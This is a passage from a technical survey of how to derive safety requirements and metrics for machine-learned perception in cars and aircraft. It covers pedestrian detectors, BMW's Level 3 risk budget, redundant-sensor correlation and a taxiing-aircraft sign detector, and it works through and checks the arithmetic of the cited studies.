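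Siddique argues that even a good draft can narrow engineers' search if they read it too early, because they spend their time checking what the model found and doubt themselves when they think of something it left out. Siddique estimates, without measuring it, that checking takes 60 to 70 percent of their effort. The paper suggests either that people and the model work separately and a lead analyst then merges their lists, or that the engineers finish their own analysis before asking the model for gaps. Both approaches take more time than correcting a draft, so they lose some of the time savings that made the language model attractive.

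## Stating what the component must do and which errors count

Once engineers know that missing a pedestrian is dangerous, they have to write a requirement that a test can check. "Detect every pedestrian" is not specific enough, because the concept of a pedestrian is what Shahbeigi and Hawkins call "inherently unspecifiable". People disagree about whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a police officer on a horse is a pedestrian, and a detector learns whatever the people who labelled its training images decided. Even a perfect definition would not settle which misses matter, since a car that misses a pedestrian 200 metres away behind a fence hurts nobody.

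### Partial specification

Shahbeigi and Hawkins see partial specification as a practical way forward. Engineers write down what they are sure of and leave the rest to the training examples. Here are some invented examples:

| Kind of statement | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient condition | Any upright figure with a head, a torso and two walking legs is a pedestrian | Show the detector such figures and count every miss |
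| Necessary condition | No pedestrian is more than three metres tall | Reject any reported pedestrian above that height |
| Invariance | Light snow does not change the answer | Add snow to an image and compare the two answers |

Invariance is the easiest to test because nobody has to label the images. An engineer can take any footage, alter each image and check whether the component's output changes. The sufficient condition is harder to test because "leg", like "pedestrian", can't be defined in pixels. To pick out the figures that meet the condition, a program needs some model of the human body, such as a jointed stick figure fitted to the image.

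A wheelchair user is under three metres tall but has no walking legs in view, so neither condition settles the case. Engineers can sometimes close such gaps by requiring more than they need. A requirement to detect any object taller than 30 centimetres in the car's path covers wheelchair users, and lidar with ordinary software can largely satisfy it. But the car will stop for cardboard boxes, and it still won't identify which objects might start walking.

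The training and test examples have to settle the remaining cases, so engineers write requirements for the data as well. These requirements are testable only if they are specific. For example, engineers can check whether a test set contains at least 500 wheelchair users at distances of 40 to 60 metres, but not whether it contains a "sufficient range" of pedestrians.

### If a human can see it

An invariance requirement, such as one that snow in an image must not change the model's answer, needs a limit on the amount of snow, because a blizzard that hides everything should change the answer. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base this limit on human vision in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. If a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's either.

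They measure the change with a standard score for image quality. Zero means no visible damage, and one means that no visual information is left. To find the limit, they showed pictures to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each, asked whether there was a car, and looked for the amount of change at which accuracy fell significantly. For artificial frost the limit was 0.84, which gives this requirement:

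accuracy on frosted images (change ≤ 0.84) ≥ accuracy on the original images

A second version requires only that the model give the same answer before and after the change, whether or not that answer is right. Checking this takes no labels, so engineers can do it on raw footage from the road.

Hu and colleagues used a hazard analysis to choose which image changes to test. They started with a HAZOP checklist for computer vision, kept the 954 of its 1,470 entries that were relevant to single images, and tested eight changes, including blur, brightness and noise.

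None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, but not all of them clearly failed. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, was right on 99.53 percent of the clean images and 99.08 percent of the noisy ones. Because of the uncertainty in the test, it could have passed only by scoring about one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones, which would have put it above 100 percent. Some other models did clearly fail. One, tested on low-resolution pictures, lost eight points when the contrast changed.

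*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 7,718 people and 14 kinds of change, each ranging from an untouched picture to an unrecognizable one. No model matched people over the whole range. People coped about equally well with different types of noise, but the models did not, so a model that passes with one type may fail with another.

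For a safety engineer, the main weakness of this approach is that it limits how much worse a model may get but not how bad it may be. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians in both clear weather and frost would pass. The limits are also specific to one set of pictures, and for frost the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on the low-resolution set. In both studies, models classified whole pictures, which is easier than finding people in a street, and neither study covers a person half hidden by a van. Human eyesight is also a low standard at night, when a driver may not see someone in dark clothes in time.

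### Pedestrians at a crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, tried to derive a full set of requirements for one case. The team, from Bosch and the University of York, considered a self-driving car on British roads in daylight and in variable weather. The car as a whole must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They derived these requirements for the detector:

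| Requirement | Reason given |
|---|---|
| From 50 metres away, identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position | Comfortable stopping distance from 60 km/h on a damp road |
| Miss nobody in more than one in five frames | Computing power is limited, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame |
| Place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position | This leaves a sufficient safety margin |
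| Work in every situation in the operating domain | Outside it, the car switches to a fail-safe mode or manual driving |
| Keep working despite defined component failures, such as a scratched lens | Sensors wear out |

AMLAS later used the first of these as an example, but the arithmetic behind it does not work. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking slows the car by about 20 km/h per second. From 60 km/h, the car then stops in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, travelling 25 metres. The other 25 metres would allow a second and a half of reaction time, which may be sensible, but the paper doesn't mention it.

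The one-in-five rule has two possible meanings. If no five consecutive frames may include more than one miss, the detector never loses anyone for longer than a single frame. If the rule is an average, the detector may miss someone in six frames in a row every second, because the camera takes 30 pictures a second. The car travels more than three metres during those six frames, and a component that ignores only single-frame changes could conclude that the person had gone. Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the rule because they did not have the rest of the car's software.

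They give no calculation for the permitted error of 50 centimetres. It also fits badly with their assumption that anyone within a metre of the crossing intends to cross. A detector could place someone who is 80 centimetres from the crossing at 1.3 metres and still be within that limit, and the car would then ignore them.

Each requirement therefore has a stated reason, which is more than many projects manage, but no figure follows from a tolerable rate of accidents.

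The data requirements were more successful. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote 14 of them, to make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and used them to check JAAD, a public set of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. JAAD had no pelican crossings (a British type with traffic lights), no fog, no sunsets, nobody running, nobody with an umbrella and no people with disabilities. In most of the images, the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. A high score on JAAD would not have revealed these gaps. However, several requirements include a "sufficient range" of something without defining "sufficient".

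Requiring balanced data, with similar numbers of examples for every class and feature, helps a model learn the rare ones. But if a test set contains as much fog as sunshine, engineers have to weight the results by the operational profile.

The team also trained a detector on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over several levels of false alarms. The rate was 8 percent for unobstructed pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall and 47 percent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. If the car's camera, whose images are 1,280 pixels wide, has a field of view of 50 degrees, an adult 50 metres away is about 47 pixels tall. The detector therefore performed worst at about the distance that the first requirement specifies.

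### When the true value can be measured

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that estimates the charge of an electric car's battery from its voltage, current and temperature. A laboratory can measure the current that flows in and out of a cell and compare the total with the model's estimate, whereas no instrument can determine whether a shape is a pedestrian.

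Engineers can also say which error is dangerous here. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat, release gas or catch fire. If the charger stops when the estimate reaches 90 percent, the estimate can be up to ten percentage points too low before the battery is overfull. This is a complete requirement, with a unit and a direction, and engineers can check it on every charging cycle in a test.

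Skoglund and colleagues do not set a limit of this kind. They assign the model to ISO/PAS 8800 and the ordinary parts to ISO 26262, and add a simple non-AI monitor that checks the voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous estimate. They simulate faulty sensors by forcing single bits of the input data to stay at 0 or 1. Voltage faults disturbed the estimates most and temperature faults least, although bits stuck at 0 had distorted the temperature data more than the other two inputs. An engineer could not have predicted a fault's effect on the model from its size alone.

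They compared the model's estimate under each disturbance with its own estimate from clean data, not with the true charge, so the results show how sensitive the model is to bad inputs but not how wrong it is. The model was also trained on only six cycles, all discharges, while the worst hazard arises during charging. A measurable true value makes the requirement much easier to write, but someone still has to write it and test the model against it.

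### Two detectors with the same recall

For pedestrian detectors, engineers often fall back on recall, which counts every miss equally. Suppose two detectors each face 1,000 pedestrians, half of them 60 metres ahead of the car and half 30 metres ahead.

| Detector | Missed at 60 m | Missed at 30 m | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 90% |
| B | 0 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 90% |

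If the brakes take half a second to act and then decelerate the car at 6 m/s², the car needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and A is the safer detector. If A misses someone at 60 metres, it still finds them at 30, in time to stop. B misses one in five of the people who step out 30 metres ahead, and then has only about half a second to find them before a collision is unavoidable.

At 80 km/h, B is safer, because the car needs 52 metres to stop and B detects everyone at 60 metres. Once the car has begun to brake, it can keep braking even if B then stops detecting the person. A misses one person in five at 60 metres. If A first detects one of those people at 30 metres, the car hits them at almost 60 km/h.

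The detector in the crossing study resembles A because it has a high miss rate for small figures. It might be adequate for a car that drives only in 30 km/h zones.

The simplest improvement is to weight misses by distance, but giving nearby misses more weight ranks A above B at both speeds. Time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, works better. The person 30 metres away is 2.2 seconds from the car at 50 km/h, and the person 60 metres away is 2.7 seconds from it at 80 km/h. A metric that counts only misses between two and three seconds before a collision therefore correctly ranks A higher in town and B higher on the faster road. This metric is still crude because it leaves out later misses, when braking can still turn a death into an injury, and does not account for whether the person is in the car's path.

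The third option is to measure how the detector's errors change the car's plan. Engineers run the planning software twice on the same scene, once with the true positions of everything in it and once with the detector's output, and compare the two paths. If the detector misses someone walking away along the pavement, the plan stays the same and the miss isn't penalised. If it misses someone in the lane, the plan no longer includes braking. However, the score depends on the planner. If the planner ignores a child waiting at the kerb, it will produce the same path whether or not the detector finds the child, so the metric will count that miss as harmless. Engineers would also have to repeat the measurement whenever the planner changed.

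All this is an argument that weighted metrics predict harm better, not evidence that they do. A proper test would be to rank several detectors by each metric, run them all in driving simulations, and see which ranking best matches the crashes.

### ISCaP: from crashes to missed frames

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, derive their metrics from the crash itself. Their template, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), covers the part of a safety case that connects the accident rate of the car to the errors of one component. Engineers first list hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with a sequence of errors that could cause a crash in it. The contribution of each pattern to the crash rate is then

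P(situation) × P(error sequence, given the situation) × P(crash, given both)

In the worked example, a car approaches a stationary car at up to 40 km/h. Its lidar detector reports ten times a second, and its tracking software forgets an object only after nine missed frames in a row. Salay and colleagues used simulation and some physics to find that the car would then have to go without braking for about half a second, or five more frames, before it could no longer avoid a crash. Fewer than 14 misses in a row are therefore harmless.

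The metric that follows is the share of frames in which the detector misses the car directly ahead. Missing a car parked at the side of the road does not count. These are the results:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share of frames missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit, allowing for sampling error | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in one approach (at most 55 frames) | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

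The chance of a dangerous sequence, weighted by how common the two kinds of scene are, is about 10⁻⁴ per approach. Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stationary car every 500 metres and that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash, which gives an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per metre.

That limit looks low because it is given in crashes per frame. At ten frames a second, it allows one crash about every 126 hours, or 5,000 kilometres. The true rate should be lower, since both assumptions are pessimistic, but no regulator would accept the figure as it stands.

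Crowded scenes make up less than 5 percent of the driving but almost 90 percent of the total calculated risk. The detector did slightly better in crowds than elsewhere, and its upper limit there is high only because the test included so few crowded frames. If more testing brought that limit down to 6.7 percent, the total would fall more than eightfold without any change to the detector. An engineer who looked only at recall would probably have started retraining the detector.

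The weak point is the assumption that each miss is independent of the last. Salay and colleagues accept that this fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If one stationary car in a thousand is a kind the detector never recognizes, the chance of a dangerous sequence is at least 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the limit they calculated. To fix this, engineers would have to treat unusual cars as a separate condition, as the example does for crowds, and find enough of them to test.

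Salay and colleagues did not check whether their metric predicts crashes better than recall does. Its advantage is that an engineer can follow every step from the missed frame to the crash and dispute any of them.

### Perception contracts: working back from the controller

ISCaP estimates how often a sequence of errors leads to a crash. A perception contract instead defines how large an error the rest of the system can tolerate. Suppose a car has to start braking by the time the gap to the car in front is 25 metres, and its controller brakes when the reported gap falls to 30. The car is safe as long as the detector never overstates a gap of 25 metres by more than five. If the controller instead brakes at 35 metres, the detector may overstate the gap by ten. Engineers can therefore derive the permitted error from the controller without knowing what current detectors can achieve.

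A contract assigns to each true state of the car a set of permitted reports. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the two conditions it must meet:

1. Conformance: whatever the true state and the weather, the detector's report falls within the permitted set.
2. Correctness: whichever report in the set the controller receives, it keeps the car in a safe state.

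Engineers can check correctness by analysing the controller and the physics of the car, but they have to test conformance because it depends on the trained model.

Miao and colleagues use the idea to correct a car's perception while it drives. They reverse the contract to find, for each report, the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of these. If the detector reports a gap of 30 metres in fog, and the true gap could be anything from 22 to 34 metres, the car behaves as if the gap were 22.

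A simulation tested this on a car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With two real vision models, it crashed or left its lane in 45, which were all the scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, or 73 percent, and the corrected drives took only 2.8 percent longer on average than drives with perfect perception.

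The results differ sharply between controllers, although the vision models and the correction were the same:

| Controller | Unsafe scenarios | Made safe |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 6 |
| Second | 15 | 12 |
| Third | 15 | 15 |

A buyer given a single accuracy figure for this detector would know very little about whether the car was safe.

In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true state at some point lay outside the set the correction calculated. Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car is safe if this never happens. But they had to learn the sets from data, using a second neural network trained on three hours of simulated driving. On new data the sets contained the true state only 91.2 percent of the time, so the system did not always meet the proof's condition. They expect any method that learns the sets from data to have the same problem.

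A contract that allows no exceptions is also hard to reconcile with a risk target, which always permits some failures. One option is to use the contract to define what counts as an error and then limit how often errors may occur, for example to one encounter in 10,000. The controller determines how large an error is permitted, but the frequency limit has to come from the component's share of the risk budget.

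## Dividing the risk budget among components: BMW's Level 3 driving system

Werling and colleagues show one way to derive a component's share of the risk budget, starting from accident statistics. They describe the safety framework behind the development and regulatory approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks at something else. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced the system for Germany, and it went on sale in 2024. BMW left it out of the updated 7 Series in 2026, for reported reasons that don't concern safety. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), the technology is expensive and drivers can use it in only a few situations. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level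 3 Autonomous Driving*, adds that demand was weak and that development continues.

The figures in the paper are not those of the real car. Werling and colleagues chose their examples to explain the method clearly, and warn that this made them less realistic, "particularly regarding numerical values". The examples therefore can't be used to judge how safe the car was.

### From accident statistics to a single encounter

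The framework's target is a positive risk balance against human drivers. In the example, human drivers cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours. That is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, including 10⁻⁸ deaths. The framework also includes a safety factor, but the example gives no value for it.

Engineers then list the hazard scenarios and estimate the risk of each:

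injuries per hour = encounters per hour × P(wrong reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury)

If the resulting risk is too high, Werling and colleagues can change the product or set a safety requirement. In their example, a tree falls into the gap in front of the car 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the car never reacts and one collision in ten causes a severe injury, the risk is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or 0.4 percent of the human rate, so they accept it without either measure. Automatic lane changes would need a failure rate that looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so they drop that function in the example.

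The scenario that leads to a requirement is a partly blocked lane. The car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car suddenly has that vehicle in front of it. Data from customers' cars put this at once in 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour. Without a reaction the car always hits the vehicle, and one collision in ten kills someone. Werling and colleagues allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, which gives

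permitted failure probability = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter

The system may therefore fail in one encounter in two million.

The 10⁻⁹ is a tenth of the human death rate, but the paper gives no rule for assigning a tenth to this scenario. The share is provisional, and engineers can later move some of the budget to another scenario if the system does better in one than in the other. The first division among hazards is therefore a judgement, and only the later steps are calculated. The example also assigns the whole 5 × 10⁻⁷ to perception, whereas a real budget would have to reserve some for the brakes and for the software that estimates where the lane is.

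The result also fits badly with ISO 26262. A failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter amounts to 10⁻⁸ wrong reactions per hour, which is the standard's target for random hardware failures at ASIL D. Yet this hazard is only ASIL B under the standard's tables, because the situation is fairly rare.

BMW would need about two million encounters without a failure to demonstrate a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter by testing the whole system. At one encounter every 50 hours, that would take 100 million hours of driving, which is impractical. Staging the scene two million times on a test track would be impractical too.

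### Two votes out of three

Werling and colleagues avoid this test by splitting perception into three channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar. Each channel has its own neural network, tracks the objects ahead and checks whether the car still has room to stop. If at least two channels signal for emergency braking, the car brakes. A single channel therefore can't prevent braking by missing a vehicle or cause it by detecting one that isn't there. A separate "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving, and the vote matters only when that channel reacts too weakly. The real car uses a slightly more complicated version of this design.

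To estimate how often the vote fails, Werling and colleagues suppose that the three sensors, here called A, B and C, missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. They estimate each failure probability as

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This is the expected failure probability given the test results, assuming every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely before testing. It prevents a sensor with no misses from getting a failure probability of zero. The estimates are 1/1002 for A, 2/1002 for B and 3/1002 for C.

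The vote fails if two or more sensors miss the pedestrian. If their misses are independent, the probability is

P(A)·P(B) + P(A)·P(C) + P(B)·P(C) − 2·P(A)·P(B)·P(C)

Each of the first three terms includes the case in which all three sensors miss, so that case is counted three times, and the last term takes two of them away. With the numbers filled in:

(2 + 3 + 6) / 1002² − 12 / 1002³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

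Engineers who tested the whole system as a black box would need about 91,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Werling and colleagues round this to 100,000 and conclude that the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

But almost all of that saving comes from assuming independence. If no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in the test, the black-box estimate from the same 1,000 encounters is 1/1002, about 90 times the estimate that assumes independence. Three misses are far too few to show whether the sensors tend to miss the same people.

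A failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is also 22 times too high for the partly blocked lane. The paper reuses the same counts for that scenario but misprints the three estimates as 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, a tenth of their correct values. A reader who used the misprinted values would calculate 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and think the design met its limit.

For three equally good channels, the limit works out as

3p² = 5 × 10⁻⁷, so p ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁴

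Each channel is allowed to miss about one vehicle in 2,450. By the same estimate, about 2,450 encounters with no misses by any channel would be enough to show that the channels meet this limit, instead of two million. Redundancy is attractive because it reduces the testing needed. This approach also gives engineers a failure probability for one trained component that they can trace back to a number of deaths, which the standards for cars do not.

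However, redundancy does not lower the integrity level required of each channel here. ISO 26262 lets engineers build an ASIL D function from two ASIL B elements, but only if each element meets the safety requirement on its own. A channel that is known to miss some vehicles does not meet it, so all three channels have to stay at ASIL B.

### Late detections

A late detection is better than none, because the car may still stop in time or at least hit the vehicle more slowly. Werling and colleagues therefore describe each channel by a safety performance variable, a measure of how far a component departs from its requirement. Here, the variable is the distance at which the channel first estimates the vehicle's position and speed accurately enough.

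Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h and the three channels detect the vehicle at 40, 18 and 10 metres. The second vote arrives at 18 metres. If the system takes 0.3 seconds to react, the car travels another 5 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs 20 metres to stop but has only 13, so it hits the vehicle at about 35 km/h. A pass-or-fail test would count this as a failure, the same as a collision at 60 km/h, and would overstate the risk of injury.

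Engineers next have to find out what shortens the detection distance. In the example, they suspect four factors: the stopped vehicle's sideways position, its angle, the automated car's speed, and rain. They first change one factor at a time and leave the others at their low setting. After 100 runs on a test track, only the sideways position and the speed seem to matter. They then try all 16 combinations of high and low settings, in 96 runs, and find that the angle matters too.

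The first experiment missed this because it varied the angle only at low speed. In the formula that generated the artificial data, the angle has no effect at low speed but a large effect at high speed. A team that tests its detector one condition at a time can make the same mistake with rain, darkness or the colour of a car.

The factors, the detection distances and the injuries then go into a Bayesian network. A computer uses the network to simulate the encounter many times, a procedure called stochastic simulation:

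1. It draws a speed, an angle and a position for the stopped vehicle, in combinations as common as those in the data from customers' cars.
2. It draws a detection distance for each channel, given those conditions.
3. It calculates when the second vote arrives and how fast the car is going when it hits the vehicle, if it does.
4. It looks up the probability of injury at that speed, for the people in both vehicles.

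Across 100,000 simulated encounters, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury was (5.6 ± 1.1) × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At 0.02 encounters per hour, this scenario alone would cause 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times as many as human drivers cause in all scenarios combined.

Failed votes have a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so even if every one severely injured somebody, they would account for only about a fifth of the risk. The rest must come from encounters in which the car braked too late. The figures are invented, but they show how a requirement that limits only the miss rate can leave most of the risk unaddressed.

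Sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the result, showed that the automated car's speed strongly affected the result. At higher speeds, the channels detect the vehicle later and the car needs more room to stop. More accurate control of the brakes would have made little difference.

In the data from customers' cars, vehicles stop between the lanes because the next lane is congested, so the designers limited how much faster than the next lane the car may drive. They set that limit to keep the system within its total risk budget, but Werling and colleagues give neither the limit nor the remaining risk. They reject two other remedies. The channels would react sooner if they didn't wait for several consistent readings, but the car would then brake for objects that aren't there. A lower top speed for the whole system would make it available too rarely.

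So the designers met the target without improving any of the three detectors. In a simple top-down division, each component gets a share of the risk budget and its developers have to meet it. Here the share depends on how the car drives, and changing the driving can be much easier than making a detector ten times better. But the designers can't set a detector's requirement until they have the simulation, and the simulation needs data from existing detectors. Werling and colleagues suggest starting with assumptions from earlier projects and replacing them as data come in. In their experience, the estimated risk mostly falls during this process, but sometimes jumps when real data replace an assumption.

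### When the sensors miss the same vehicle

The permitted 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ per channel is correct only if the channels fail independently. Suppose instead that 1 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that affects all three at once. The probability of such a shared miss is

0.01 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁶

That is eight times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ allowed for the whole system, before counting any misses that coincide by chance. To compensate, each channel has to be much better:

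| Share of misses common to all channels | Permitted failure probability of each channel | Encounters without a miss needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,450 |
| 1% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 |
| 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 |
| 100% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,000,000 |

At 10 percent, redundancy has lost nine tenths of its value compared with the 1 percent case, and the third sensor hardly helps.

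Werling and colleagues acknowledge that independence is the weak point, and call it an assumption for a "first analysis". They first address this weakness through the design. The channels use different physical principles, and their developers train them on separately collected data and check the shared development tools for errors. The example system also does not operate in rain, which would affect several sensors at once.

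The second defence is to measure how the channels perform in the scenario itself. Radar and lidar both sometimes have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. An average over all traffic would hide this weakness, so engineers estimate each channel's performance from encounters with stationary vehicles only.

They add any condition that affects several channels to the Bayesian network, even if its effect on each channel is weak. If a condition is either present or absent, they split the test data by whether it is present and estimate the failure probabilities separately. Suppose one stopped vehicle in a hundred is a low, empty trailer, and each channel misses 2 percent of these trailers but only 0.021 percent of other vehicles. Each channel's average miss rate is still 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. But the vote fails for about 0.12 percent of the trailers, which comes to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ over all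 encounters, or 24 times the limit. The channels fail independently within each group of vehicles, but their failures are correlated overall because every channel misses trailers more often.

A conventional fault tree easily misses this because it treats the events at the bottom of the tree as independent. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) illustrates the problem with two redundant sensors and, like BMW, uses a network to represent the shared conditions.

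Neither method helps with a shared cause that nobody has thought of. Reliability engineers often allow for such causes by assuming that a fixed share of failures is common to all channels, as in the table above. Werling and colleagues mention this approach, the beta-factor model, but say the share is hard to estimate from such rare failures. Their worked example doesn't include this allowance, but it should, because even 1 percent changes the requirement for each detector by a factor of eight.

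### How often detectors fail together

The available measurements suggest that 1 percent is optimistic. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of small neural networks on the same task and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the networks always fail together. For handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate sets. Giving the two networks different architectures made almost no difference. Training them to avoid each other's errors lowered the correlation further, but past a certain point this training made the pair less accurate.

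Different views helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. This is the closest the experiment came to separate sensors, and it supports BMW's choice of three physical principles over three cameras. But 0.25 is still a long way from independence. For two channels that each fail with a small probability p, and whose failures have correlation ρ,

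P(both fail) ≈ ρ·p + p²

If two channels each fail with probability p = 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter and their failures are independent, both fail together about once in six million encounters. If their failures have a correlation of 0.25, both fail together about once in 10,000 encounters.

These were toy problems, and Gottschalk and colleagues call the results preliminary. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) provides figures from real traffic. Cao, Jaber and colleagues ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. The last column below is the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both detectors would miss an object if their misses were independent.

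| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

At every distance, the two detectors miss the same object more often than they would if their errors were independent. Within 10 metres, the camera detector misses 19 percent of all objects but a third of the objects that the lidar detector misses. Splitting the data by distance, as BMW's framework would recommend, therefore removes only part of the dependence.

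These detectors are much worse than anything a manufacturer could put in a Level 3 car. The objects include traffic cones and partly hidden things, and BMW's channels have several chances to detect a vehicle as they approach it. The excess may therefore differ for channels that miss one vehicle in 2,450. The dependence between BMW's channels could be weaker if the shared misses are mostly hidden objects that hardly matter. It could also be stronger, because a good detector catches the easy cases, and the few vehicles it still misses may be difficult for every sensor.

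Some evidence suggests that cameras and lidar have different weaknesses. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that camera detectors depend more on a pedestrian's distance and apparent size, and lidar detectors more on speed and on attributes of the pedestrian. Cao and colleagues found that the camera alone detected 16.8 percent of traffic cones but only 2.9 percent of trucks. A second type of sensor is clearly worth having, but nobody has proven that engineers may multiply the miss rates.

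Using different sensors also doesn't protect against faults in what they share. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays the data before the system combines them, and calibration errors that shift the position of objects while every sensor still appears to be working. In BMW's simplified design, all three channels also rely on the same speed reading and lane estimate. If the lane estimate is wrong, all three can detect a vehicle correctly and still place it in the next lane.

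Engineers could in principle measure the dependence between channels in their own system, but that again requires an impractical amount of data. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much data it takes to show that the correlation between two channels is low enough. For a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷, their formula gives more than five million encounters, even if the true correlation is zero. This is more than the two million failure-free encounters that redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary. So many are needed because both channels rarely fail in the same encounter.

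*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) therefore requires an analysis of independence before redundant channels can have separate targets. The analysis has to draw on both the design and tests in conditions where engineers suspect several sensors will fail together, since joint misses are common enough there to count. Engineers still have to choose an allowance for causes they haven't thought of. If they choose 1 percent, they need about 20,000 encounters without a miss, which a manufacturer might manage on a test track.

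## Turning a component's budget into an error rate: an aircraft sign detector

BMW's method produces a permitted failure probability per encounter, but developers measure a detector's errors per image, and a camera takes many images during one encounter. Pai converts the per-encounter probability into a per-image error rate for a detector of no-entry signs on a taxiing aircraft. The derivation is short enough to check by hand, and parts of it have informed the EUROCAE and SAE committees that are drafting aviation's standard for trained models.

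### The alert and its budget

No-entry signs mark places where a taxiing aircraft must not go, such as the wrong end of a one-way taxiway. Pilots watch for these signs, and the system warns them in case they are distracted. A forward-facing camera sends images to a neural network, which detects whether each one contains a no-entry sign. Ordinary software then uses 12 successive outputs to determine whether to confirm the sign. If the sign is confirmed, a controller sends an alert to the cockpit. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out.

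The design comes from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the network has to recognize a sign from 85 metres away. The pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 m/s². That leaves little time for detection:

- reaction: 15.4 × 3 ≈ 46 metres
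- braking: 15.4² / (2 × 6) ≈ 20 metres
- detection: 85 − 46 − 20 ≈ 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds

Twelve images fit into that time if the network processes about ten per second.

Because the pilots remain the main safeguard, a failed alert is only a minor hazard, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The cockpit warning system, the controller and the sign detector have no backups, so in the fault tree the alert fails if any one of them fails. The budget for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft encounters two no-entry signs on an average flight, so the budget is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft encounters one sign on the way to the runway and one after landing. Here, "approach" means one encounter with a sign.

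The justification for the halving is unclear. Pai bases it on the two signs and an average flight time of four hours, but the flight time is irrelevant if the 4 × 10⁻⁴ applies to a whole flight. If it applies to a flight hour, like the 10⁻³ above it, the aircraft encounters half a sign per hour on average and may miss 8 × 10⁻⁴ of them. The whole-flight reading is stricter, so the halving at least errs toward safety.

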